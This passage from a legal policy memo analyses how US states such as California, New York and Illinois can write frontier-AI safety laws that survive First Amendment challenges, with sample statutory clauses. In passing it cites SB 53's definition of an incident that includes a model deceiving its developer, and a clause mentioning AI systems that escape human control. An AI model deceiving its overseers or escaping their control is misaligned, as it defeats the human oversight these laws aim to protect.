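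The vote on this point was 5 to 4. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, who had written *Minneapolis Star*, dissented because Congress's findings praised local and educational programming, which she took as proof that Congress favored certain content. Findings in an AI bill should therefore describe dangers and leave out any view on which models give balanced or truthful answers.

In *Leathers v. Medlock* (1991), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld an Arkansas sales tax that covered cable television, because it was a general tax on many goods and services and did not single out a small group of speakers. FIRE's *Leathers, Commissioner of Revenues of Arkansas v. Medlock et al* lists the features that make it suspect to treat speakers differently: a threat to particular ideas, a focus on a small group, and discrimination based on content.

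### Testing the compute and revenue trigger

A law that covers developers above 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue does well on viewpoint and content neutrality, since neither threshold depends on what a model says. Its weakness is that it covers few developers. The law firm Akerman estimates that the Illinois law reaches perhaps a dozen companies. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, arrives at a much smaller number using estimates by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computation behind notable models. As of May 2026, Epoch listed three models above 10^26 operations, xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which would mean the law covers two companies.

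The estimates differ so much partly because developers rarely publish their training compute. New York and Illinois will publish lists of the large developers that have filed disclosure statements, which should settle how many there are. Even a dozen companies is a small group, about as many as the 11 publishers in Minnesota.

The state's best defense is its reason for covering only some developers. In *Minneapolis Star*, Minnesota wanted revenue, which it could have raised by taxing businesses generally. A state that wants to prevent mass casualties can say that it chose the companies building the most powerful models because those models pose the danger. The Court accepted this kind of special characteristic as a reason for different treatment in *Turner I* and again in *TikTok v. Garland*, where Congress had singled out one app by name. It's unsettled whether *Minneapolis Star*, a case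 about taxing the press, applies with full force to safety rules for software companies. A court would probably use intermediate scrutiny and uphold the coverage rule if the duties imposed on covered developers were sound.

The revenue test is harder to defend as a measure of danger, because higher revenue doesn't make a developer's model more dangerous. SB 53's findings give a different reason for the test, which is to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. That is a legitimate aim, and legislatures often spare small businesses. But the same findings acknowledge that models from smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and a challenger would quote that sentence to argue that the law leaves out some of the risk it is meant to address. A state can respond that it doesn't have to solve the whole problem at once. The findings would support the test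 better if they explained that large companies can pay for testing and security that a start-up could not.

The most exposed part of the trigger is the fee that large frontier developers must pay in New York and Illinois. Each state divides the cost of running its program among them in pro rata shares. This is a special charge on a few companies that produce expression, which is uncomfortably close to the facts of *Minneapolis Star*. If only two or three companies qualify, one of them could pay most of the bill, as the Star Tribune did. The states have a real defense, because the charge covers only administrative costs, and in *Cox v. New Hampshire* (1941) the Supreme Court allowed a fee for parade permits on that basis. But neither law caps the amount, and Illinois can also collect deficits from earlier years. The senator can avoid the fight:

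> The agency shall pay the cost of administering this act from general appropriations.

The price is that a future legislature could starve the program by cutting its budget. A capped fee would be a reasonable compromise.

She could also move some duties out of the AI bill. The Court in *Minneapolis Star* said that newspapers must obey antitrust and wage laws like everyone else. If the duty to prevent theft of model weights were in a general cybersecurity statute that also covered banks and hospitals, an AI company would have little basis for claiming it was singled out. However, a standard written for every industry might be too weak to stop a foreign intelligence service from stealing a frontier model.

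### Four ways to draw the line

Besides compute and revenue, a law could base coverage on whether a model shows a dangerous capability in tests or is put to certain uses.

| Trigger | Risk in a speech case | What the developer must know in advance | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Low. The number ignores content, but few companies may exceed it | How much computation it plans to use, including later training | Capable models that need less computation |
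| Revenue | Low to moderate. It favors small speakers over large ones | Last year's revenue, including affiliates | Well-funded start-ups with few customers |
| Measured capability | Moderate to high, depending on whether the test grades answers or actions | Nothing certain until it has trained and tested the model | Capabilities that the tests fail to bring out |
| Type of use | Low for running machinery, high for uses defined by subject | What its customers will do with the model | Theft, and misuse that nobody announces |

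A model's capability comes closest to what a legislature cares about. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which had reportedly found thousands of software flaws in major operating systems on its own. According to CSIS, the White House then briefly considered requiring a government review before such models were released, but settled on a voluntary program in June. Officials reacted to what the model could do, and its training compute played no visible part in their response.

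Capability has two drawbacks as a legal trigger, though. First, if the test grades written answers, the content objection to dangerous-capability testing would also apply to the rule for who is covered, so the trigger should rest on acts such as breaking into a computer network. Second, a developer can't know its model's capabilities before training. It would learn that it is covered only after testing, when the weights have already been on its servers for weeks, and the duty to guard them should start earlier than that.

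The senator can use both triggers in sequence. Compute decides who must test, and a test result then adds a duty that doesn't restrict speech:

> If a developer's own tests show that a covered model can find and exploit unknown software flaws without human help, the developer shall store the model's weights under the security measures in subsection (f).

Basing extra duties on the capabilities a model shows in testing does not restrict the model's answers. But it rewards a company for inadequate testing, since a model that fails to show the capability brings no extra duty.

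Use triggers work well when the use is physical. A rule for AI systems that control power stations or water treatment plants regulates the operation of equipment, and the operator knows what kind of plant it runs. A rule for AI systems "used to provide medical or political information" singles out speech by subject and would face the same objection as the Arkansas tax. A more basic problem for catastrophic risk is that the company that trains a general-purpose model doesn't control what customers do with it, and a person planning an attack won't declare the purpose. Use triggers therefore suit duties on the business that deploys a system better than duties on the company that trained it.

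Some legislators have tried using computing cost instead. A separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly would cover a model if it took more than 10^26 operations or if its compute cost exceeded $100 million. That is broader than SB 1047, which required both. Michigan's H.B. 4668 covers developers that spent over $5 million on compute for a model and over $100 million on models in the previous 12 months.

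A cost threshold is as neutral as a computation threshold, but harder to define. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, reportedly cost about $6 million, but CSIS notes that total spending seems to have been far higher. Whether the law covers such a model depends on whether it counts failed experiments before the final run. A drafter who uses cost should specify whether they count, because otherwise the company and the attorney general could calculate different totals from the same accounts.

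### How a fixed number ages

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation, so a fixed computation threshold that covers the most dangerous models today will cover a smaller share of equally dangerous models later. If the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of r each year, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today will take 10^26 / r^t operations after t years.

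| Years later | If the requirement falls threefold a year | If it falls sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |

Both rates are assumptions, and a legislature should get current estimates before relying on either. Even at the slower rate, a developer could reproduce the original capability after two years with about a ninth of the computation, far below the threshold. The European Union's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on models trained with at least 10^25 operations, a tenth of that threshold. The EU threshold would stop covering the original capability after a little over two years at the threefold rate, and after about 15 months at the sixfold rate.

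GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, may already show this effect. It is not among the three models on Epoch's list, but the list contains estimates, and GPT-5 may have used more computation than outsiders can confirm. If it fell below the threshold, SB 53's framework duty, which covers only a company's frontier models, would apply to GPT-4.5 but not to GPT-5.

Companies can also save computation through distillation, training a smaller model on the output of a larger one. New York's earlier bill covered distilled models that cost at least $5 million in compute. The legislature removed that tier, which CSIS thinks would have missed small, powerful models made in other ways. The threshold's decay matters most for models with published weights, since a developer below the threshold can release one without a framework and nobody can recall it.

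An outdated threshold would weaken the law's defense in court as well as the protection it provides. The state's answer to *Minneapolis Star* is that the danger comes from large training runs. If ten companies below the threshold offer models as capable as those above it, the state is burdening a few speakers for a reason that applies equally to others.

Lowering the threshold to 10^25 would help on both counts. CSIS reports that around fifteen models on Epoch's list fell between 10^25 and 10^26, so the number of covered models would rise from three to about eighteen, and a larger group looks less like a target. The senator could keep the revenue test to avoid burdening small companies, though it would also exempt some of the added models.

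### Newsom's objection and the updating clauses

Before any of these laws existed, California Governor Newsom (2024) wrote in *SB 1047 Veto Message* that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might be equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was deployed in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and that it would hold large models to strict standards even for basic functions.

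The objection about small models is sound, and the table above quantifies it. Newsom's preference for looking at how a model is used is less convincing for catastrophic risk, because a model that helps someone make a pathogen may be running as an ordinary chat service, with no high-risk setting to trigger the rule. He also didn't hold to the objection for long. On September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto, he signed SB 53, which uses the same 10^26 threshold and adds the revenue test.

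SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend, by January 1, 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the law's definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. The department must consider whether a company could tell before training that the law will cover it, how simple the definitions are to apply, and whether outsiders could verify the result. These criteria favor definitions based on compute over ones based on capability, because a company can plan how much computation it will use but can't be sure before training how the model will score on tests.

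Updating the laws through these reports is slow. New York's first report with recommended updates is due on January 1, 2028. The Illinois report is due a year later, about two and a half years after Governor Pritzker signed that state's law. By then, a capability that took 10^26 operations in July 2026 would take about 6.4 × 10^24 at the threefold rate and about 1.1 × 10^24 at the sixfold rate. The reports are only advisory, so each state's legislature would still have to pass a bill. Similarly, an earlier version of SB 53 would have let the attorney general report on risks from smaller developers, but covering them would have required new legislation. The European Union lets its AI Office designate a smaller model directly. This is faster, but in the United States a challenger could accuse the official making the designation of choosing targets.

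The senator can avoid both the wait and the accusation by writing the change into the statute:

> The threshold is 10^26 operations. On January 1, 2028, and each January 1 after that, it falls to one-third of the previous year's number, but not below 10^24.

Every company can calculate the threshold years ahead, and no official chooses which companies it covers. The schedule would be wrong if efficiency improved faster or slower than threefold a year. If improvement slowed, the law would start to cover models weaker than the ones that worried the legislature, and a company covered for that reason would have a better argument that including it serves no purpose.

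## Writing disclosure and reporting duties

The senator's bill requires covered developers to write a safety framework and report critical safety incidents. She also wants them to publish some of this material, because outsiders can catch a company breaking its promises only if they know what it promised. An order to publish can be harder to defend than an order to redesign a product, because a written report is clearly speech, while lawyers can argue about whether model weights are.

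### Why an order to publish is compelled speech

The U.S. Supreme Court has recognized a right not to speak since *West Virginia State Board of Education v. Barnette* (1943), when it held that public schools could not force children to salute the flag. The right also covers statements of fact. In *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), the Court struck down a North Carolina requirement that professional fundraisers tell potential donors what share of past donations had reached the charities, even though the figure was true and donors might well have wanted it. The Court treated the requirement as content-based because mentioning the figure would change the fundraiser's pitch. An order to publish a page about an AI model likewise changes what the company says, so the starting point is strict scrutiny.

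Governments routinely make businesses disclose ingredients, interest rates and drug side effects. Courts allow most of this because they give commercial speech less protection than other speech. The core of commercial speech is an offer to do business, such as an advertisement, but some courts extend the category to facts that help people decide whether to buy or invest. A disclosure duty in this category faces one of two easier tests.

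The Central Hudson test comes from a 1980 case about a New York rule that banned an electric utility from promoting the use of electricity. The Supreme Court accepted that saving energy was a substantial interest and that the ads raised demand, but it struck down the ban because the ban also covered ads for energy-saving devices.

Zauderer review comes from a 1985 case about an Ohio lawyer, Philip Zauderer, who advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees. He didn't mention that they might still owe court costs. The Court let the state discipline him for the omission because an advertiser has only a minimal constitutional interest in withholding accurate facts about his own services.

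| Element | Central Hudson test | Zauderer review |
|---|---|---|
| Speech covered | Commercial speech that is lawful and not misleading | Required disclosures that are purely factual and uncontroversial |
| State's interest | Substantial | Substantial; some judges accept only the prevention of deception |
| Link between law and interest | The law directly advances the interest | The law is reasonably related to the interest |
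| Limit on the burden | No more extensive than necessary, which later cases read as a reasonable fit | Not unjustified or unduly burdensome |

Judges disagree about which test applies to an ordinary disclosure law. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes several positions. Many courts use Zauderer review for laws that make a business disclose facts and the Central Hudson test for laws that restrict its speech. Under this approach, Zauderer review covers health warnings and country-of-origin labels on meat as well as misleading ads. Some courts start with Central Hudson and skip Zauderer if the law survives that test. Businesses that challenge disclosure laws argue that Zauderer review should apply only when the state is correcting a deceptive ad, because the Supreme Court has never used it for anything else. Few judges have adopted that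 position.

If the businesses win their argument that Zauderer covers only disclosures that correct advertising, a duty to publish safety reports would no longer qualify for that lenient standard. The senator should write each publication duty to pass the stricter Central Hudson test, so that it survives even if Zauderer doesn't apply.

### How the easier tests became harder to reach

In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court considered a California law aimed at crisis pregnancy centers, which encourage women not to have abortions. Licensed centers had to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion. Unlicensed centers had to state that they had no license. The Court held, 5 to 4, that both notices were probably unconstitutional. *Zauderer* review didn't apply to the licensed centers' notice, because it described the state's services instead of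 the centers' own, and because abortion is "anything but an 'uncontroversial' topic". The notice for unlicensed centers failed even under *Zauderer*, because California had shown only a hypothetical problem and a center with a two-word billboard would have had to add a 29-word statement in as many as 13 languages. The majority said it was not questioning long-accepted health and safety warnings.

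*NIFLA* gave challengers a new argument, that the facts in a required statement are controversial. The Ninth Circuit rejected it in 2019 in a case about a cell-phone radiation notice, but according to Sokhansanj and Arnold, courts have since struck down cancer warnings about acrylamide and glyphosate because scientists disagreed about the risk. Those rulings make a mandatory label such as "This model may help people build weapons" harder to defend, because a developer could cite experts' disagreement about how much today's models help.

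Two Ninth Circuit decisions in 2024 narrowed what counts as commercial speech. *X Corp. v. Bonta* concerned a California law that required social media companies to report twice a year on how their terms of service defined and handled hate speech, extremism, disinformation, harassment and foreign political interference, with statistics on the posts they had flagged. Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Much of California's Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law (AB 587)* (2024) counts at least 161 separate disclosures.

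The court held that these reports were not commercial speech and that requiring them probably failed strict scrutiny. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California Social Media Platform Reporting Mandate Likely Violates the First Amendment* (2024) reprints the court's reasoning that a platform's existing terms may be commercial speech, but its opinions about those terms and its reasons for them are a different kind of speech. The companies also had to describe their practices in categories the state had chosen. A company could report that it had no definition of hate speech, but the court thought this answer also revealed a position. X had not appealed the separate duty to post terms of service, so that part stayed in force.

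In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, decided a few weeks earlier, the Ninth Circuit had taken a similar view of risk reports. California's children's online safety law required businesses to assess whether each online service that children were likely to use could expose them to harmful content, and to plan how to reduce the danger. The court held that this made companies give opinions and enlisted them as censors for the state. It applied strict scrutiny, kept the reporting requirement blocked, and told the trial court to reconsider whether the rest of the law could stand without it. The reports were confidential and went to the attorney general only on request, but the court said the First Amendment can apply even when the government is the only reader.

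### Drug prices and carbon emissions

States have done better with laws that ask mainly for numbers. Oregon requires drug makers to file a report when a drug costs $100 or more a month and its price has risen by at least 10 percent in a year. The report covers the maker's costs, revenue and profit on the drug, and the factors that contributed to the increase. A trial judge struck down the requirement, partly because it made companies justify themselves on a controversial subject. The Ninth Circuit reversed that decision in *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025). It classified economic information about a particular product on the market as commercial speech and held that the requirement survived intermediate scrutiny, so it didn't need to decide whether *Zauderer* applied.

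Judge Carlos Bea, dissenting in part, would have upheld the duties to report prices and sales revenue, but he thought that making a company explain its pricing strategy compelled noncommercial speech. The majority's contrary view helps drafters of AI laws because it suggests that a state may sometimes require a company to explain a decision as well as report a number, at least when the decision concerns the price of one product.

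The climate ruling of November 9, 2026, *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, is closer to AI safety, and its result was split. Business groups challenged two California laws. SB 253 requires large companies to report greenhouse gas emissions from their own sources (Scope 1), from the energy they buy (Scope 2), and from their suppliers, customers and others (Scope 3). SB 261 requires companies to publish reports on the financial risks that climate change poses to them and how they are responding.

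The Ninth Circuit let Scope 1 and Scope 2 reporting go ahead. According to the law firm WilmerHale's summary, *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026), the court saw these figures as facts about a company's own operations that matter to investors, much like product warnings. The reporting did not require companies to accept blame for the emissions or endorse the state's climate policy. The court applied intermediate scrutiny, again without deciding on Zauderer, and credited studies finding that mandatory reporting had cut emissions by roughly 7 to 8 percent.

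The court applied strict scrutiny to Scope 3 reporting and found the requirement probably unconstitutional because it concerned the conduct of third parties. A company would have to collect their data or rely on industry averages, and the court thought the connection to any investment decision too remote. SB 261 failed as a whole. According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), the court distinguished past emissions from predictions about future laws, lawsuits and reputational harm. It objected that SB 261 made companies give value-laden judgments on a contested political subject within a framework set by the state. California could have encouraged voluntary disclosure or regulated emissions directly.

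Judge Mark Bennett, who had joined the *X Corp.* opinion, would have blocked all of SB 253. National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* reports his view that facts about a company don't become commercial speech merely because investors find them useful. The Supreme Court may soon take up that dispute. The drug makers have asked it to hear the Oregon case, now called *PhRMA v. O'Day*. According to SCOTUSblog's *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. O'Day*, the first question is whether aiming to correct product-specific gaps in what buyers know is enough for a law to get intermediate scrutiny and survive it. On June 22, 2026, the Court asked the federal government for its views. Morgan (2026), a lawyer at the Washington Legal Foundation, cites an estimate that the justices take 70 to 75 percent of the cases in which they make this request.

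### xAI v. Bonta

The leading test of an AI disclosure law involves training data. California's AB 2013, whose duties began on January 1, 2026, makes developers of generative AI offered to the public in California post a "high-level summary" of the datasets they used. The summary must cover twelve topics:

1. the sources or owners of the datasets
2. how the datasets serve the system's purpose
3. the number of data points, which may be a range
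4. the types of data points
5. whether the data includes copyrighted, trademarked or patented material
6. whether the developer bought or licensed the data
7. whether it includes personal information
8. whether it includes aggregate consumer information
9. whether the developer cleaned or modified the data, and why
10. the period of collection
11. the dates when the developer first used the data
12. whether the developer used synthetic data, meaning artificially generated data

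Elon Musk's company xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI, sued on December 29, 2025. It claimed that the law compelled speech, took its trade secrets without compensation and was too vague to follow. OpenAI and Anthropic posted summaries without suing, and xAI posted one too.

Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law on March 4, 2026. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* reprints much of his reasoning. He found that the summaries were probably commercial speech because they give people choosing between models information about them, such as whether a model had trained on medical data. He saw nothing in the law's text meant to influence what xAI's models say, and he set aside a supporter's statement that xAI cited as evidence of that motive.

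Bernal was inclined to think the summaries factual and uncontroversial, but he declined to use Zauderer review because the Supreme Court had rarely used it outside misleading advertising. Under the Central Hudson test, he found it hard to believe that no consumer could use the information. But he said fuller evidence might show that the summaries were of little use or that the law was broader than necessary. He found that xAI had a "distinct possibility of prevailing", which was less than the likelihood of success it needed for a preliminary injunction.

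The other claims also failed at this stage. Bernal thought the list of topics made "high-level summary" clear enough. Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator* reports that he found xAI's trade secret claims too general because the company had not shown how its datasets differed from its competitors'.

On appeal, xAI asked the Ninth Circuit for strict scrutiny, arguing that California was discriminating by viewpoint and that even a partial list of sources could show rivals what data to collect. California wants the most lenient test. It replied that the summaries are factual product disclosures that help people compare systems, and that xAI still had not named a specific secret it would have to reveal. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad ruling for xAI could also endanger SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, but supporters of AB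 2013 quoted there expect California to win.

A three-judge panel heard the case on November 18, 2026. *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026) reports that the judges seemed skeptical of xAI and cited the drug-price and climate rulings. But Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). The court had not ruled as of November 28, and AB 2013 remained in force. Even if California wins, the ruling will settle only whether to block the law while the case continues.

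Judge Forrest's question points to a flaw that the senator can avoid. AB 2013's summary must include the twelve topics but is not limited to them, so a company can't be sure when it has disclosed enough. The law also reaches back to systems released since January 1, 2022. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, notes that this could strengthen the trade-secret claim, because the outcome depends partly on what confidentiality a developer could reasonably expect at the time. Two sentences fix both problems:

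> The summary shall cover the topics listed in this subsection and no others. This section applies only to models first released after its effective date.

The price is that the public learns nothing under this section about models already in use.

### Four drafting rules

The cases favor asking for facts instead of judgments. A first attempt at a publication duty might read:

> A developer shall publish an assessment of the dangers that its model poses to society.

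A company could comply only by making predictions and deciding what counts as a danger, the same kind of judgment that doomed SB 261. The senator should ask for a record of what happened:

> When a developer releases a covered model, it shall publish a list of the tests for catastrophic risk that it ran on the model, with the date and measured result of each.

Test dates and scores are facts about the past, like last year's emissions. The word "measured" limits the disclosure to such facts. Without it, a company might have to publish a judgment such as "acceptable risk". The limit also makes the disclosure less helpful to readers, who may learn that a model scored 62 on a virology exam without learning whether the company finds that alarming.

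A disclosure should also describe the company's own product, because that connection helps make it commercial speech. This clause would repeat the Scope 3 mistake:

> A developer shall report each year on the harm that people cause with its models.

The developer doesn't have most of that information and would have to estimate it. A better clause concerns what the company itself offers and does:

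> A developer shall state, for each covered model it offers to customers, the model's intended uses, the limits the developer places on use, and whether anyone outside the company tested the model for catastrophic risk.

It would be tempting to add the number of accounts suspended for asking about weapons. The company has that number, but it would resemble the statistics on flagged posts in *X Corp.*

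Disclosures about catastrophic risk are less naturally connected to a product than disclosures about training data. Bernal's reasoning rests on customers choosing between models, but most victims of an engineered pandemic would never have been customers. In the climate ruling, the court treated emissions figures as commercial speech because investors use them, then let California rely on its interest in cutting emissions, which benefits everyone. An AI bill can likewise identify buyers or investors who would use the information, such as a hospital deciding which model to license, and then rely on public safety as a further interest. The state would need evidence for that interest, as California had for emissions.

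The company should also be free to describe itself in its own terms. A legislature that is alarmed about AI will tend to write something like this:

> A developer shall explain how it addresses the unacceptable dangers of AI-designed weapons and of AI systems that escape human control.

The clause treats both dangers as real and unacceptable, and the company has to answer on those terms. A developer that considers fears of losing control of AI misguided would have to write as if it agreed with them. The senator can ask for the document the company actually uses:

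> A developer shall publish the safety framework that it follows, in its own words.

This is closer to posting existing terms of service. But frameworks become harder to compare, and a company could leave out a danger it doesn't take seriously. The senator can partly make up for this through her bill's operating duties, such as testing, which don't require the company to publish an opinion.

Finally, sensitive information should go to a regulator instead of the public. The senator might start with this:

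> A developer shall describe every critical safety incident on its website within 72 hours.

An early public account may be wrong, and it may tell attackers which weakness to try. The revised clause reads:

> Within 72 hours of learning of a critical safety incident, a developer shall tell the agency which model was involved, what happened and when, and what the developer has done in response. The report is exempt from public-records requests.

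Keeping reports confidential spares the company from delivering a message to its customers and weakens any claim that the state destroyed a trade secret. It also shows a judge that the state chose a narrower burden. But confidentiality doesn't make a duty to report opinions constitutional, as *NetChoice v. Bonta* illustrates. States also sometimes fail to keep reports secret. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court struck down California's demand for charities' donor lists after evidence that the state had accidentally posted nearly 2,000 confidential forms online.

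Secrecy also changes the interest that the state can claim. California defends AB 2013 by saying that consumers need the information, and it could not say that about a report no consumer may read. A confidential duty therefore needs a different purpose in its text:

> The purpose of these reports is to let the agency respond to incidents and warn other developers.

### SB 53 and the RAISE Act under these rules

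SB 53 follows some of these rules better than others, and New York's amended RAISE Act closely resembles SB 53. The duties below are ranked from strongest to weakest, and their grades are predictions.

| Duty in SB 53 | Closest precedent | Outlook |
|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about a new frontier model | Scope 1 emissions and AB 2013 | Strongest |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state | Oregon's drug-price reports | Strong |
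| Publish the safety framework | Terms of service in *X Corp.* for the state; SB 261 against it | Uncertain |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | Children's risk reports in *NetChoice v. Bonta* | Weak |
| Publish summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments | SB 261 and *NetChoice v. Bonta* | Weakest |

The basic facts include the model's release date, the languages it supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. These facts describe a product on the market, and stating them requires no opinion about the model's dangers.

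Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. New York allows 72 hours for an ordinary report. California's report must include the date, a short plain description, whether the incident involved internal use of a model, and the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident. The requirement to give reasons is the most vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge, because the company has to apply the state's definition to its own incident. That definition includes a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows increased catastrophic risk, which is a matter of judgment. The senator could instead have the company describe the event and let the agency classify it.

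A court could uphold the framework duty or strike it down. A challenger would argue that SB 53 imposes the state's framing on a contested subject, as SB 261 did, because it lists the topics a framework must cover and supplies its own definition of catastrophic risk. California would answer that companies describe their own safeguards, choose their own thresholds, and don't have to predict how AI will change the world. California's argument is probably the better one for topics about practices, such as how a company secures unreleased weights or who makes its decisions. It is less convincing for a company's account of which capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk.

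The published risk summaries are the most vulnerable to challenge. When a large frontier developer releases a new model, it must summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results. A court could easily see these summaries as predictions on a disputed subject. Under strict scrutiny, the state would have a compelling interest in preventing mass death, but the company would point out that a confidential report could serve that interest with less compulsion. California's best reply is that the summaries only recount assessments the company has already made under its own framework. That reply would be stronger if the law required measured results, as the sample clause does.

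Summaries about internal use go only to the state, which helps with tailoring. But they concern models the company may never have sold, so they are hard to classify as commercial speech. They may therefore have to survive strict scrutiny, and the state's best argument would be that it has no other way to learn about a danger inside a company's offices.

SB 53's redaction clause protects all of the law's publication duties. A company may remove passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. AB 2013 has no comparable clause, which is partly why xAI could bring a trade-secret claim. Sokhansanj calls provisions like SB 53's a safety valve, but says they may undercut transparency.

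### What confidentiality costs the public

Oregon shows how much a trade-secret exception can hide. By May 2020, drug makers had claimed trade secrecy 4,865 times in 1,112 reports, more than four claims per report. The drug makers' association put the total above 10,500 by December 2023. The state may publish a claimed secret when the public interest requires it, but as of the Ninth Circuit's 2025 ruling it had never done so. An AI developer with a broad right to redact could publish a framework whose most important thresholds are blacked out. The senator can at least let the regulator see them:

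> A developer that withholds a passage from a published document shall give the agency the full text and its reason for withholding the passage.

The regulator then becomes the only outsider who can check the company's claims. If the regulator is short of staff or reluctant to confront a large employer, nobody else will know that it missed something. Reporters and independent researchers lose a source they use to find problems officials overlook. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, a page by an advocacy group that supports the law, argues that removing certain training data is probably the best safeguard against misuse for biological and other mass-casualty weapons, and that outsiders can't tell whether a company has done so unless it discloses its data. Customers also lose information, so a hospital could keep running a model for months after its developer had privately reported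 a serious failure.

The state can make up some of this loss by speaking for itself. In *NIFLA*, the Supreme Court pointed out that California could have run its own campaign to tell women about its services. Similarly, a company can give an agency the facts in confidence, and the agency can publish the judgments that would be risky to demand from the company. SB 53 has the Office of Emergency Services publish anonymized annual summaries of incident reports from 2027. The senator could go further:

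> Each year the agency shall publish, in its own words, the number and kinds of incidents reported and its view of the risks they reveal. It shall name the developer involved in an incident one year after receiving the report, unless naming it would help an attacker.

The Ninth Circuit upheld Oregon's reporting requirement even though the state posts most reports by default, so a duty to name developers after a one-year delay has a reasonable chance in that court. But during that year, customers wouldn't know which company's model had failed.

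## Attaching safety conditions to government purchases and funding

Every duty in the senator's bill so far is an order backed by a penalty. The state can also attach safety conditions to its purchases of chatbots and coding tools, its research funding, and its tax breaks. A government has more freedom when it sets terms for its own money than when it regulates, because a company that dislikes the terms can turn the money down and carry on as before.

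The rule against unconstitutional conditions limits the government's freedom to set terms on its purchases and funding. A government generally may not require someone to give up a constitutional right, such as free speech, in exchange for a benefit. Most disputes are about whether a condition defines what the government is paying for or uses the payment to control something else.

### Where the buyer's freedom ends

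The government's freedom to attach conditions to its funding was at its widest in *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991). The federal government paid for family-planning projects, and its rules forbade staff in those projects to counsel patients about abortion or refer them for one. The Supreme Court upheld the rules, 5 to 4. It reasoned that a government may fund one activity without funding the opposite one, so Congress can pay for a program to encourage democracy abroad without having to pay for another that encourages fascism. The clinics could still discuss abortion in separate programs that they funded with their own money.

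*Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (*AOSI*, 2013) came out the other way because the condition also applied to what recipients said outside the funded work. Congress paid private groups to fight HIV overseas, but only if each group adopted a policy opposing prostitution. Some groups worked with prostitutes to prevent infections and feared that the pledge would drive those people away. The Court struck down the requirement 6 to 2, reasoning that an organization can't profess a belief when it spends government money and drop the belief when it spends its own. In dissent, Justice Antonin Scalia argued that the government was only choosing partners who shared its goals. The majority admitted that the line between defining a program and controlling speech outside it is often unclear.

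Drafters can avoid some of that uncertainty by relying on *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006). Law schools had restricted military recruiters because the military excluded openly gay people. Congress responded by denying federal funds to universities that gave military recruiters worse access than other employers. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law, reasoning that Congress could have ordered the schools to admit recruiters, so it could also make access a condition of funding. The law governed what schools did and left them free to protest. A safety duty that a legislature could impose directly should therefore also survive as a condition.

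The government's motive for ending a contract also matters. Keen Umbehr hauled trash for a Kansas county and often criticized its commissioners, and the county ended his contract. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), the Court held that the First Amendment protects contractors from losing a contract in retaliation for their speech. The county could still win by proving that it would have ended the contract anyway, or that its interests as a customer outweighed his interest in speaking. The Court did not decide whether a company bidding for its first contract has the same protection.

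*NRA v. Vullo* (2024) concerned government pressure on third parties. The National Rifle Association alleged that New York's insurance regulator, Maria Vullo, offered to be lenient with the insurer Lloyd's over unrelated violations if it stopped covering gun groups. The Supreme Court held unanimously that these allegations, if true, described a First Amendment violation. Officials may criticize a group, but they may not use their power over other businesses to punish it for its views.

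### Three conditions in a state contract

Suppose the state's public hospitals want to license a frontier model to draft patient records. The senator's first condition concerns the product:

> The vendor shall protect the weights of the model it supplies under this contract against theft for as long as the state uses the model.

This condition is about as safe from a First Amendment challenge as a condition can be. It describes what the hospitals are buying, and under *FAIR* the state could probably impose it directly. It may also protect people outside the hospitals, because a company that sells everyone the same model protects all its customers when it secures the weights for the state. But a company that builds a separate version for government could satisfy the condition and leave its main model less secure.

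Her second condition goes further:

> The vendor shall run the tests in Exhibit A on every model it develops.

If a hospital contract required a developer to test models that no hospital will use, the state could argue from *FAIR* that it may impose this condition because it could order the tests directly. That argument is only as strong as the legal case for the direct order. Since some tests grade a model's written answers, a company could say that the state was using its money to shape speech outside the contract, as Congress did in *AOSI*.

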